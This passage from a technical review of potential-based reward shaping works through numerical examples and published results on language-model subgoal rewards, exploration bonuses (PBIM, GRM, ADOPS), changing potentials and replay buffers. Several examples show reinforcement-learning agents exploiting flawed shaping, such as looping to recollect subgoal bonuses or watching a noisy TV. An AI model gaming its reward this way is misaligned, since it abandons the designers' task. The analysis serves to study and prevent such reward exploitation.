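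Suppose the direct route to a reward of 1 takes 20 steps and an errand adds 10. With γ = 0.99, the errand lowers the task return from about 0.82 to 0.74. Suppose also that the agent completes the errand at step 10, when the old subgoal scores 1 and the next one 0.2. For c = 1, the remainder is 0.90 × 0.8, or about 0.72. This exceeds the loss of about 0.08 in task return, so the agent runs the errand.

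### Collecting the bonus again by replanning

The algorithm queries the language model for a new plan at regular intervals and when the agent takes too long on a subgoal. If the agent can undo its progress, a new plan may restore a completed subgoal, and the agent can complete it again.

For example, suppose an agent can pick up a key and drop it. Before it has the key, the state scores 0.5 for "pick up the key" and 0.1 for "open the door". Once it has the key, the scores are 1 and 0.3. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by picking up the key under the first subgoal. The program then switches to the door subgoal, so the agent loses only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by dropping the key. A new plan restores the first subgoal, and the agent has a net gain of 0.3. As with the bicycle, the reward for progress exceeds the penalty for undoing it.

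The loop's value depends on how often the program replans. With γ = 0.99, c = 1 and a new plan every 20 steps, repeating the loop forever is worth about 1.5. Finishing is worth at most about 1.2 if opening the door ends the task with a reward of 1 and the terminal potential is zero. With a new plan every 1,000 steps, discounting makes later rounds almost worthless.

The repair is to score each state under the subgoal that applies there:

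F = γΦ(s',g') − Φ(s,g)

In the program, this means calculating the reward after the completion test and any replanning. In the key example, picking up the key now gives a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and dropping it gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the loop produces no net reward.

The corrected reward penalises the agent for picking up the key, which can look like a mistake. The designer can avoid this by adding the number of completed subgoals to the score. The potential then rises from 0.5 to 1.3 when the agent picks up the key, and the shaping reward is positive. This potential is still valid if the count is part of the enlarged state and the agent is penalised for any reduction in the count when a new plan restores an old subgoal.

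The progress reward model of Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem in a similar way. One function identifies the current subtask, and another combines progress on all the subtasks into a single score. Both functions depend only on the current state, so the score for s' already reflects any change of subtask.

Even with the repair, the policy's input in the algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues includes the current subgoal but not the rest of the plan or the time until the next replanning. The corrected rewards still telescope, but a single value estimate can cover situations with different futures.

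Some designers openly give up the guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains language-model agents for tasks such as web navigation, argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical because the true potentials are unknown. An inaccurate potential may be unhelpful, but invariance does not depend on the potential's accuracy, so this is not a reason to give it up.

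### A numerical check without a change of subgoal

Hounwanou and colleagues tested their result on a task with three states. Moving forward takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ and then to the final state s₂, with a reward of 1 for the last step. The other action, "stay", gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent in s₀, even from s₁. The discount factor is 0.9. They compared the four possible fixed policies under several potentials, and always moving forward was best under each one.

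The check has no subgoals, so it could not reveal the missing remainder, but it does reveal a second fault in how the final state is treated. With Φ = 1 everywhere, the published value of the best policy falls from 0.90 to 0.71. If shaping only subtracted the starting potential, the value would be 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. The difference of 0.81 is γ²Φ(s₂), the terminal potential discounted over two steps. Hounwanou and colleagues say this term vanishes, but it cannot vanish in an episode that ends after two steps.

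With a negative potential, this leftover produces a wrong answer. The table shows the same task under their formula with Φ = −3 everywhere, including the final state, so each step earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3.

| Policy | No shaping | Φ = 1 | Φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward to the end | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.47 |
| Stay in s₀ forever | −1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Alternate between s₀ and s₁ forever | −0.47 | −1.47 | 2.53 |

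With Φ = −3, both ways of never finishing beat finishing, and alternating is best.

Their method would not produce this potential, because its scores are never negative and c is positive. In this task, finishing is already the best policy, and a positive terminal potential makes it more attractive. The optimal policy changes only if Φ(s₂) is below about −1.7, regardless of the potentials of s₀ and s₁. The check therefore could not have failed with any scores the method allows, and large potentials in s₀ and s₁ did not make it more demanding. In a task with both good and bad endings, positive scores can also change the optimal policy.

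The proof assumes a process that never stops. The final state can fit that assumption if the agent stays there forever and keeps receiving shaping rewards. With Φ = 1, those later rewards add up to −0.81 when discounted to the start, and the value becomes −0.10, as the theorem predicts. With Φ = −3, the value of finishing rises to 3.90, and finishing is again the best policy. In a program that stops at s₂, setting the terminal potential to zero has the same effect.

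Hounwanou and colleagues also ran a training pilot on a 6×6 version of MiniGrid's DoorKey task. They switched shaping off (c = 0) because scoring states would have required about two language-model calls per step and taken weeks on their hardware. Over three runs of 30,000 steps each, an ordinary learner succeeded in 28.1% of episodes and the learner with language-model subgoals in 9.3%, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. The completion test never matched the planner's wording, so no agent advanced to a second subgoal. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about the shaping reward or the bonus for completing subgoals.

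## Turning exploration bonuses into potentials

Subgoals can guide an agent only if somebody knows roughly how to solve the task. When nobody does, designers often reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and hope that it finds the task reward along the way. This extra reward is called an exploration bonus, or intrinsic motivation. The 1999 theorem does not cover it because it is not derived from a potential, but a program may be able to convert it into a form that preserves the optimal policy.

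### Why exploration bonuses depend on history

The simplest bonus is α/n for the nth visit to a state, where α sets its size. Counting doesn't work on camera images, because an agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so other methods use a prediction error. Curiosity (2017) trains a network to predict what the agent will see next and uses the size of the error as the bonus. Random network distillation, or RND (2018), trains a network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The error is larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so it works as a rough substitute for a visit count.

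These networks keep learning, so the same state earns a large bonus early in training and almost none later. A fixed potential over states cannot reproduce this decline. Adding a short summary of the episode is enough for subgoals but not here, because the bonus depends on network weights that reflect everything the agent has seen since training began.

An exploration bonus that hasn't been converted into a potential can change the optimal policy. In the standard "noisy TV" example, a curious agent watches a screen of random images forever because it can never learn to predict the next one. RND is less prone to this, but agents trained with it in Montezuma's Revenge tend to seek out danger, which RND's developers called "dancing with skulls".

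### Taking the bonuses back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, start from the observation that any bonus already has the difference form. Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t, and Uₜ the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then Uₜ = Fₜ + γUₜ₊₁, which rearranges to

Fₜ = γ(−Uₜ₊₁) − (−Uₜ)

The bonus is therefore the shaping reward for the potential Φₜ = −Uₜ, the negative of the bonuses still to come. The program doesn't need to calculate this potential because it already has the bonus.

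So far nothing has changed, and the agent still collects U₀ in total. The potential also depends on the agent's actions, the fault that defeated DPBA, an earlier conversion. Forbes and colleagues deal with both problems through the terminal potential. For an episode of n steps they set it to −U₀/γⁿ instead of zero. In practice, the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when it receives the following amount in place of the last bonus:

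−[F₀/γⁿ⁻¹ + F₁/γⁿ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ]

The divisions make up for discounting, so the converted bonuses add up to zero over the episode. This method is called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM).

The four-state task shows the effect. Let γ = 0.9, and let the bonus be 0.4/n for the nth visit to a state within the episode, counting the start as the first visit to A. The table follows an agent that steps to B, returns to A and then finishes.

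| Step | Raw bonus | PBIM | Each bonus taken back one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B to A | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| A to G | 0.40 | −0.72 | −0.22 |
| Discounted total | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

With the raw bonus, this detour is worth 0.81 + 0.90 = 1.71, while finishing directly is worth 1.4, so the agent prefers the detour. With PBIM, the detour is worth 0.81 and finishing directly is worth 1, the same as without any bonus.

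In the proof, the converted bonuses from an arbitrary step t onwards add up to −[F₀/γᵗ + … + Fₜ₋₁/γ], which cancels all the bonuses the agent received before step t. The agent's action at step t cannot change this sum, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

The conversion requires that episodes end, because an agent that could move between A and B forever would never have its bonuses subtracted. It also requires that no bonus depend on later actions. Visit counts, curiosity and RND meet this condition. Forbes and colleagues name empowerment as an exception, since it rewards states according to how much influence the agent's future actions have.

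Bonuses that always add up to zero can only help a learner that does not predict the later deduction. Forbes and colleagues deliberately put the deduction at the end of the episode so that the agent will follow the bonuses for a while before it learns that they add nothing to the return. A learner such as REINFORCE gets no guidance from them because it credits each action with all the reward that follows, so each bonus and its deduction cancel within the same return.

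The delay can also mislead a learner that updates each estimate from the next one. Suppose a Q-learner has always finished directly, so its stored value for A is 1. The detour then appears to be worth 0.4 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.39, because the table doesn't record that the reward for finishing is 0.72 lower after a detour. To fix this, the state has to include the amount still to be deducted, just as it would have to include whether the learner has picked up a flag.

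Forbes and colleagues address a different side effect. When all bonuses are positive, the large penalty at the end can teach the agent that places near the goal are bad. Their normalized version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus given before the last step, so both the bonuses and the final adjustment average about zero.

### Choosing when to repay

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, let the designer spread the repayments over the episode. In their Generalized Reward Matching, or GRM, the agent receives at step t

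F'ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t,i) Fᵢ

where the sum runs over the steps i from 0 to t. The matching function m(t,i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every bonus, the shares add up to 1 by the end of the episode. If they added up to 0.9, the agent would keep a tenth of each bonus and could again profit from detours.
- m(t,i) is zero whenever i is later than t, so the program never takes back a bonus before the agent has received it.

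As in PBIM, the bonus itself must not depend on later actions.

The experiments use a simple family of matching functions, in which the program takes each bonus back after D steps, or at the last step if the episode ends sooner. With D = 0 each bonus cancels immediately, and with a very large D the method is PBIM. With D = 1, as in the last column of the table, the agent receives Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ. This is the difference form with the latest bonus, divided by γ, as the potential. The agent gains reward when it moves somewhere less familiar and loses reward when it goes back. If the bonus stays at F, the agent loses a little, (1/γ − 1)F, at every step.

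*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also states that GRM can reproduce every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policy, but this is true only up to a constant. GRM rewards always total zero over an episode, whereas the rewards from an ordinary potential that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 total −0.5. Adding a fixed 0.5 to the first of these rewards brings their total to zero and does not favour any policy.

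### Results in grid worlds

Both 2024 papers test their conversions on DoorKey-8×8 with a visit-count bonus. The counts depend on the agent's position and whether it holds the key, but not on the direction it faces, so the agent can earn bonuses by turning on the spot. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* derives when this increases the agent's return. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step just before the goal reduces the return by 0.005, while the second count on a new tile adds 0.0125. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting reduces it by 0.01 and the second count adds only 0.0025.

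The agents used PPO with a memory layer and trained for 10 million steps across 16 parallel copies of the environment. The table gives the average episode length at the end of training. Shorter is better, and the limit is 640 steps.

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Raw | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
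| PBIM, normalized | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

In the two harder settings, agents without a bonus never learned the task, and agents with the raw bonus learned it but took unnecessarily long to finish each episode. GRM with a delay of 10 steps gave short episodes in every setting. With the largest bonus, it also reached its final performance after about 1.2 million steps, compared with 6.1 million for the raw bonus.

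PBIM has the same guarantee as GRM but did much worse. Without normalization it failed completely in the harder settings, and with normalization its agents still took about 14 more steps than GRM's. Subtracting the bonuses late apparently kept the agents from reaching the optimal policy. The figures seem to come from a single training run per setting, so small differences between the GRM versions mean little.

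The papers also test whether the conversions can neutralise an unhelpful bonus. In cliff walking, an agent must follow the edge of a cliff to a goal, which a simple Q-learner can do without any bonus. Forbes and colleagues added a strong RND bonus and ran each method ten times. Agents with the raw bonus or unnormalized PBIM did not reach the goal, while those with normalized PBIM did as well as agents with no bonus. The researchers attribute the unnormalized version's failure to the biased penalty at the end of the episode. It may also have failed partly because the Q-table could not record how much bonus was still to be subtracted.

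In the later paper's version of the test, the raw-bonus agents did eventually reach the goal, but needed about 4,000 episodes, compared with 500 for agents without a bonus. Only the agents without a bonus and those using GRM with D = 1 found the shortest path in all ten runs.

### Correcting a bonus with value estimates

In 2025, Forbes and colleagues dropped the requirement that the bonuses add up to a fixed amount. That requirement is stricter than necessary. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every return without changing the optimal policy, but GRM would cancel it entirely. Bahrpeyma notes that the 1999 theorem allows other forms when a method uses more knowledge of the task.

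Their method, ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), gets this knowledge from the learner's own value estimates. It needs separate estimates for the task reward and the bonuses. For each action, these give two quantities:

- L, the task return that the action loses compared with the agent's current policy. It is negative if the action is better than the current policy.
- K, the extra bonus return that the action brings compared with the current policy: K = F + γV_I(s') − V_I(s), where V_I is the value of future bonuses.

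ADOPS then replaces the bonus F with

F + min(0, L − K − ε) if L is above 0

F + max(0, L − K) if L is 0 or below

where ε is a tiny positive number. If an action is worse for the task, its extra bonus must stay just below the task return it loses. If the action is at least as good, the correction makes sure that a low bonus does not make it look worse than the current policy. Any other bonus passes through unchanged.

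In the four-state task, an agent that currently finishes directly gets a task return of 1 and a bonus of 0.4. Stepping to B instead loses L = 0.19 of task return. The step gives an immediate bonus of 0.4, and the bonuses for returning and finishing are worth 0.56 from B, so K = 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.4 = 0.504. ADOPS therefore cuts the bonus for stepping to B from 0.4 to just under 0.086. This makes the detour worth just under 0.81 + 0.086 + 0.504 = 1.40, which is the value of finishing directly. ADOPS does not cancel the 0.4 bonus for finishing, so the agent's total bonus does depend on its actions.

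ADOPS does not need episodes to end, and bonuses may depend on later actions. But the proof assumes exact values for the current policy. It also assumes that the learner never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy that looks at least as good before the change and strictly better after it. The proof needs this second assumption because the correction may only make a better action look equal to the current one, and a learner that ignores ties could then keep its current policy.

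### When the value estimates are wrong

Forbes and colleagues argue that training with ADOPS using estimated values converges as it would without the bonus, provided the errors are bounded and the learning algorithm converges. This does not show that the optimal policy stays optimal despite the errors. The correction leaves a distracting action's value only ε below that of the best action. In their experiments ε was 0.0000001, so a much larger error in the estimates can reverse the order of the two actions.

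Suppose the learner underestimates the task value of stepping to B, at 0.76 instead of 0.81. It then calculates that the detour loses 0.24 and allows a bonus that is 0.05 too large. With that bonus, the detour is actually worth 1.45 and beats finishing, so an error of 0.05 reduces the agent's task return by 0.19. If the learner instead overestimates the detour at more than 1, ADOPS treats it as an improvement and leaves the whole bonus in place. If the learner undervalues a good action that it has hardly tried, ADOPS may cut the bonus that would have led it to try that action again.

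Because value estimates are worst early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a version that multiplies the correction by a weight rising from 0 to 1 during training. The agent at first explores with the raw bonus, and the guarantee applies only once the weight has reached 1.

### Montezuma's Revenge

They compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent needs an exploration bonus to score reliably. Every agent used PPO with an RND bonus. They ran GRM 10 times per version, PBIM once per version and the other methods 20 times each.

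PBIM never scored a point. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99, the penalty that cancels a first-step bonus at the end of an episode that long is more than 10¹⁹ times the bonus. After a few such penalties, the agent learned to stand still. In DoorKey, where episodes last at most 640 steps and γ = 0.995, the penalty is at most about 25 times the bonus.

In trial runs of GRM, shorter delays worked better, so the full comparison used a delay of D = 1. Both the normalized and unnormalized versions still scored significantly lower than the raw bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). PIES, which gradually reduces the bonus, did well at first but declined as the bonus approached zero halfway through training.

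All the ADOPS versions finished with higher scores than the raw bonus, but only ADOPES's margin was statistically significant (p = 0.038). A version of ADOPES with half the bonus learned fastest, which suggests that the standard bonus was too large. This support for ADOPS is limited, because it comes from one game and one modest p-value after tests of three versions. The scores also measure how much the agents learned, not whether ADOPS preserved the optimal policy with imperfect value estimates. The case against PBIM in long episodes is much stronger despite the single runs, because it follows from the formula.

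### A potential over everything the agent has experienced

Another objection to PBIM, from Lidayan and colleagues, is that taking back all bonuses at the end of an episode treats the agent's discoveries as worthless from then on, although the agent can still use them in the next episode. They define potentials over the whole training history, so the value of those discoveries carries over between episodes.

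The model behind them is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent starts out unsure which task it faces. In the paper's example, a caterpillar can eat from a weed for a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and each move between the plants costs 5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, and moving to the bush for good is worth 280 on average. Checking the bush and returning if it is bare is worth about 600. A learner that compares only fixed policies stays on the weed because it ignores the value of what it could find out, and an exploration bonus can make up for that missing value.

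These potentials exactly preserve the best learning algorithm, which is the one with the highest expected return over all the tasks the agent might face, including what it earns while learning. That algorithm may never find the best policy for the task at hand. For example, with a low enough discount factor, it never checks the bush, even when the bush is full of food.

The exact result applies when a program searches for a learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues used such a program to train a small network to play two slot machines for ten pulls. One machine, chosen at random, paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The potential was the number of times the network had pulled whichever machine paid out first. This sped up training, and the network still reached the optimal strategy. When they added the same number to the reward as a bonus instead, the network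 learned to stick with the first machine that paid out, even if it was the worse one.

For an ordinary policy, a bounded potential that never falls preserves the optimum only approximately, and only after enough time. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. In their Mountain Car test, Lidayan and colleagues removed any advantage from ending an episode early by multiplying its last potential by γ once for each step left before the time limit.

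Curiosity's prediction error does not meet these conditions, because it rises whenever the agent turns to the noisy TV and falls when it looks away. The researchers therefore replaced it with two potentials. One is a fixed model's error on the current state, which is an ordinary state potential. The other, which can only rise, is the learned model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions, smoothed over time.

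They tested this on a row of eight states, with a reward at the far end and a noisy TV near the start. With a strong enough curiosity bonus, the agent watched the TV and earned almost no task reward. With the two potentials, it found the reward sooner than an agent without a bonus and kept collecting it. PBIM, GRM and ADOPS are automatic, but this conversion requires a person to decide how to split the bonus. Between episodes, the designer can update the fixed model and the set of transitions, but has to keep the set unchanged long enough for the accuracy to level off.

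## Potentials that give the same state different values

Shaping rewards telescope only if the value added when the agent arrives in a state equals the value subtracted when it leaves. A fixed formula always meets this condition, but a learned model can break it if training changes the model between arrival and departure, or if the model's output is random and the program queries it twice for the same state.

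A potential based on a novelty score can easily give the same state different values. Suppose the potential of a state is 0.4/(n + 1), where n is the number of visits counted so far. When the agent arrives in a new state, the program adds 0.4. It then counts the visit, so it subtracts only 0.2 when the agent leaves. The agent keeps the other 0.2, so the potential acts as an exploration bonus again. The program can fix this by remembering the 0.4 and subtracting that instead.

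### The rule for a changing potential

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this fix works for any potential over states, even one that changes at every step. Write Φₖ for the potential at step k. The shaping reward for moving from s to s' is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

Each state keeps the value it had when the agent arrived there, so the potentials telescope as they do in the 1999 proof: arriving in s₁ adds γΦ₁(s₁), and leaving it subtracts the same amount. If the potentials are bounded and the terminal potential is zero, the shaping rewards from step k onwards add up to −Φₖ(sₖ), which is already fixed when the agent chooses its action. The Q-values are therefore

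Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φₖ(s)

and the ranking of actions does not change. The proof places no limit on how often the potential changes, or why.

A program breaks the rule if it scores both states with the newest network at every step. The arrival term for a state then comes from one version of the network and the departure term from the next, so the two don't fully cancel, and the agent gains extra reward by visiting states whose scores are about to fall. These differences can add up if the network changes at every step, but they hardly matter if it changes only every few thousand steps, because each change affects one state.

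An agent can settle on a policy even if its potential never settles, though some researchers believed otherwise before 2012. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The program drew a random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a state, and subtracted the same number when it left. Over 100 runs, the agents learned the 41-step route. They also learned it when the potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Both kinds of potential slowed learning, as expected, because neither contained useful knowledge about the maze.

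The rule also preserves the Nash equilibria of tasks with several agents, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by switching alone. In a two-agent coordination game, the agents reached the best equilibrium more often with random potentials than without shaping. They never settled on the outcome worth −10, even when the potentials favoured it.

With a fixed potential, a simple learner behaves as if its Q-values had started at Φ. Devlin and Kudenko show that no initial Q-values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential. An action's stored value reflects a change in potential only after the agent tries that action again, so the stored ranking can be wrong for a while. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.9 in a state with a potential of 0.5, so their stored values are 0.5 and 0.4. The potential then falls to 0, and the agent tries the worse action first. That action's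 stored value climbs towards 0.9 while the better action's stays at 0.5. The agent then prefers the worse action until exploration leads it to try the better one again.

### What the potential may depend on

The 2012 theorem describes a process in which changes to the potential are part of the task. Bahrpeyma argues that the meaning of the guarantee therefore depends on what causes those changes.

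| What Φ depends on | Example | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| The training step alone | A weight that fades on a schedule | The task with the step number added to the state |
| A tracked statistic | A belief, or a summary of visit counts | The task with that statistic added to the state |
| The learner's own parameters | Its current value estimates | Only a process that includes the learner itself |
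| Later information | An old step's arrival potential, recalculated with a newer network | Nothing, if the departure potential stays old |

In the third row, the shaping rewards still telescope along every path the agent takes, because the potentials cancel regardless of how they were produced. The agent therefore cannot gain by going in circles. But the reward for the same step keeps changing as the learner changes, so the learner has no single shaped task to solve. Telescoping does not establish whether it converges.

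The rule applies to a shaping weight that fades over time. If the program multiplies the shaping reward by the current weight wₖ, a term γᵏ⁺¹(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)Φ(sₖ₊₁) remains in the return for each state. Bahrpeyma puts the weight inside the potential instead, which gives γwₖ₊₁Φ(s') − wₖΦ(s). The difference is often tiny. If the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a million steps, Φ lies between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99, the remaining terms total at most 0.0001. But if the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 in the middle of an episode, the agent keeps half the potential of its current state. No such terms remain if the weight changes only between episodes.

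### Old rewards in a replay buffer

Many learners store each step in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, long after the potential has changed. The table compares three ways of handling the old shaping rewards in the four-state task, with γ = 0.9. The agent recorded its steps when every potential was 0, and retraining has since raised Φ(B) to 0.5. Finishing at once is worth 1 in every row.

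| Treatment of stored steps | A to B | B to A | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both original potentials | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recompute both | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Recompute only the arrival potential | 0.45 | 0 | 2.37 |

The last method adds the new potential when the agent enters B and subtracts the old one when it leaves. This makes looping forever look better than finishing, although both potentials were valid when the program first used them.

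Keeping both original potentials preserves the rewards the agent received, which telescope along the path it took. But a learner with a replay buffer compares steps from different times. Suppose a state offers two endings, worth 1 and 0.8. The agent tried the better ending when the state's potential was 0.5, and the worse one when it was 0. The stored rewards are 0.5 for the better ending and 0.8 for the worse, so a learner trained on these two steps chooses the worse ending. Recomputing both potentials corrects this, because the program then subtracts the same number from both endings' rewards.

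With both potentials recomputed, the learner faces an ordinary shaped task with a fixed potential, so the 1999 theorem applies. Each retraining changes the shaped task but not its optimal policies. For a learner that keeps a table, the sum Q' + Φ follows the same updates as the Q-values of an unshaped learner. Retraining changes Φ but not the table, so this sum shifts by the change in Φ, equally for every action in a state. Further training gradually removes this disturbance to the value estimates, and the disturbances shrink if Φ changes less with each retraining.

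Bahrpeyma points out that neither valid method gives the learner a stable target. One remedy is to change the potential only between training phases and empty the buffer each time, which wastes data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. Learners that add up rewards over several steps need extra care, because mixing versions of the potential within one sum can leave terms uncancelled.

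### What the VLM-PBRS algorithm settles

VLM-PBRS learns a potential from a vision-language model's comparisons of images. Every 4,000 steps, it queries the model, retrains its scoring network on the answers and then recomputes the shaping rewards in its replay buffer. Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem to argue that these changes preserve the optimal policies.

Bahrpeyma objects that the theorem does not cover this procedure, whichever way the program carries it out. If the program updates only the arrival potential, the terms do not cancel. If it updates both potentials, each version is a valid fixed potential, but the learner faces a series of shaped tasks instead of the single changing process in the theorem. Bahrpeyma therefore treats the invariance of VLM-PBRS as claimed but not verified.

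The published algorithm does not specify which potentials the program updates, but it suggests both. Its formula uses the same Φ for the two states, and its buffer stores the states, the action and the total shaped reward, but not the potentials. To replace only the arrival term, the program would need the old network to calculate and remove the old one. The listing is also incomplete, because the program needs the task reward and each step's images to recompute a reward, but the listing does not store the task reward separately or link steps to their images.

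If the program updates both potentials, the citation is wrong, but shaping still preserves the optimal policies because the 1999 theorem applies to each version. Updating the whole buffer also corrects steps on either side of a retraining. This matters in the Franka Kitchen tests, where episodes last 280 steps and a retraining every 4,000 steps will often interrupt one. Convergence remains unproven, and Müller and Kudenko say that the frequent changes in reward may hinder it.

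### Potentials from the agent's own value estimates

The optimal value function is the ideal potential, so designers have long tried to approximate it automatically. In 2007 Marthi computed potentials by solving a simplified version of the task, and in 2010 Grześ and Kudenko learned such a simplified value function while the agent trained. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current value estimate directly. Their potential is

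Φ(s) = β max Q'(s,a)

where the maximum runs over the actions in s, and β sets the strength of shaping.

Every training update uses the latest potential for both states, so this method amounts to recomputing both. Adamczyk and colleagues note that their setting differs from the 2012 one, and they prove convergence separately. Putting the potential into the Bellman equation gives the update

Q'(s,a) ← E[ R − β max Q'(s,·) + γ(1 + β) max Q'(s',·) ]

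If two tables of values differ by at most d, then after this update they differ by at most (|β| + γ(1 + β))d. When that factor is below 1, repeated updates bring every starting table to the same result. For a positive β, this requires

β < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The values then converge to

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − [β/(1 + β)] V(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so the optimal policies are unchanged. (The theorem as printed gives the final potential as V/(1 + β), but the proof gives βV/(1 + β).)

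With γ = 0.99, the proven range for β ends at about 0.005, yet on Atari games the method worked best with β near 2, about 400 times higher. A small example helps explain the gap. Suppose the only action in a state ends the episode with a reward of 1. The full update is then Q' ← 1 − βQ', which with β = 2 and a starting value of 0 produces 1, −1, 3, −5 and ever larger swings. But practical learners move only part of the way towards each new value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update becomes Q' ← 0.7Q' + 0.1, which settles at 1/3, as the formula predicts.

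Adamczyk and colleagues also prove that, for a simple learner of state values, this kind of shaping has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + β and dividing the rewards by 1 + β. Values of β beyond the proven range can therefore work, but the proofs do not cover a neural network trained with β = 2.

The method was tested on 40 Atari games, with five runs for each of six positive values of β and for no shaping. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. With the best β for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. Choosing the best of six settings overstates the benefit, and part of the gain may come from the higher effective learning rate. It is also impossible to tell from the scores whether the optimal policy stayed the same.

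For stability, Bahrpeyma suggests calculating such a potential from a target network, a copy of the value network that changes more slowly. Adamczyk and colleagues also expected the target network to be the better choice, but the faster-changing main network worked much better. *Length Value Model* avoids the feedback loop because its value network, which predicts how much text remains, learns from answers written by a fixed policy. Shaping therefore does not alter its training data.

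### Scores that vary at random

Language models usually pick each token at random according to predicted probabilities, so the same question can produce different scores. This doesn't prevent the scores from telescoping if the answers only serve as training data. In Franka Kitchen, VLM-PBRS samples the vision-language model's answers at random but computes the agent's rewards from a scoring network trained on them. Random labels can make that network's scores worse.

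The same state can get different values when a language model scores states as the agent moves, as in the method of Hounwanou and colleagues. They estimate two language-model calls per step, which suggests that each state is scored on arrival and again on departure.

If the program instead stores the arrival score and subtracts it on departure, the rewards telescope exactly, however random the scores are. Devlin and Kudenko's maze worked this way. Storing the score also saves one of the two calls.

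Fresh scores can still preserve the optimal policy on average. If the average score m(s) depends only on the state s, the expected shaping reward is γm(s') − m(s), which has the difference form. But individual scores no longer cancel, which adds noise. If the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the total shaping reward over a long episode has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the reward for success in many tasks. With stored scores, the standard deviation is only 0.1, because only the starting state's variation remains. For a learner that updates from single steps, the noise is about 0.14 per step with either method, so storing scores mainly helps learners that add up rewards over many steps.

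If the prompt contains information besides the state, the average may depend on that information too. Suppose the program gets the departure score after the agent has chosen an action, and includes that action in the prompt. The score is then a potential that depends on the action, so subtracting it can make the agent avoid the action that the language model rates highest.

If the prompt contains the previous state or the transcript, the average score depends on history. The terms still cancel on average if both queries use the transcript as it was when the agent arrived. They may not cancel if the departure prompt also includes what the agent did next. Storing the arrival score avoids the mismatch in all these cases, because the program scores each visit only once. The learner may still need to observe the history behind the score, as in the earlier example, where it needed to observe whether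 it had picked up the flag.

Hounwanou and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between repeated queries, but Müller and Kudenko's label test gives a related measurement. They showed the vision-language model each pair of images in both orders. In the window-opening task, the model preferred the first image in 639 of 10,000 answers and the second in the rest. Two answers about a pair are consistent only if the model chooses the first image in exactly one of the two orders. At most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images therefore received consistent answers, and at least 87% received contradictory ones.

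This measures sensitivity to order rather than random variation, but it shows how strongly a prompt's layout can affect an answer. If a program showed this model the previous image followed by the new one, and rewarded the agent whenever the model chose the new one, the agent could earn that reward at most steps, whatever it did.

### What a small systematic error can cost

Random errors that average zero do not change which policy has the highest expected return. Systematic errors can. Write the actual shaping reward as

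F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + e

and suppose that the average of e lies between −η and η at every step, whatever happened before. These errors can raise or lower a policy's expected return by at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ)

In the worst case, shaping overvalues a bad policy by this amount and undervalues the best policy by the same amount. A policy that is optimal with shaping can therefore fall short of the best task return by at most

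2η/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the bound is 2. If task returns lie between 0 and 1, that bound guarantees nothing, even though an error of 0.01 is only 1% of the range of a score between 0 and 1. To limit the loss to 0.1, the average error would have to stay below 0.0005.

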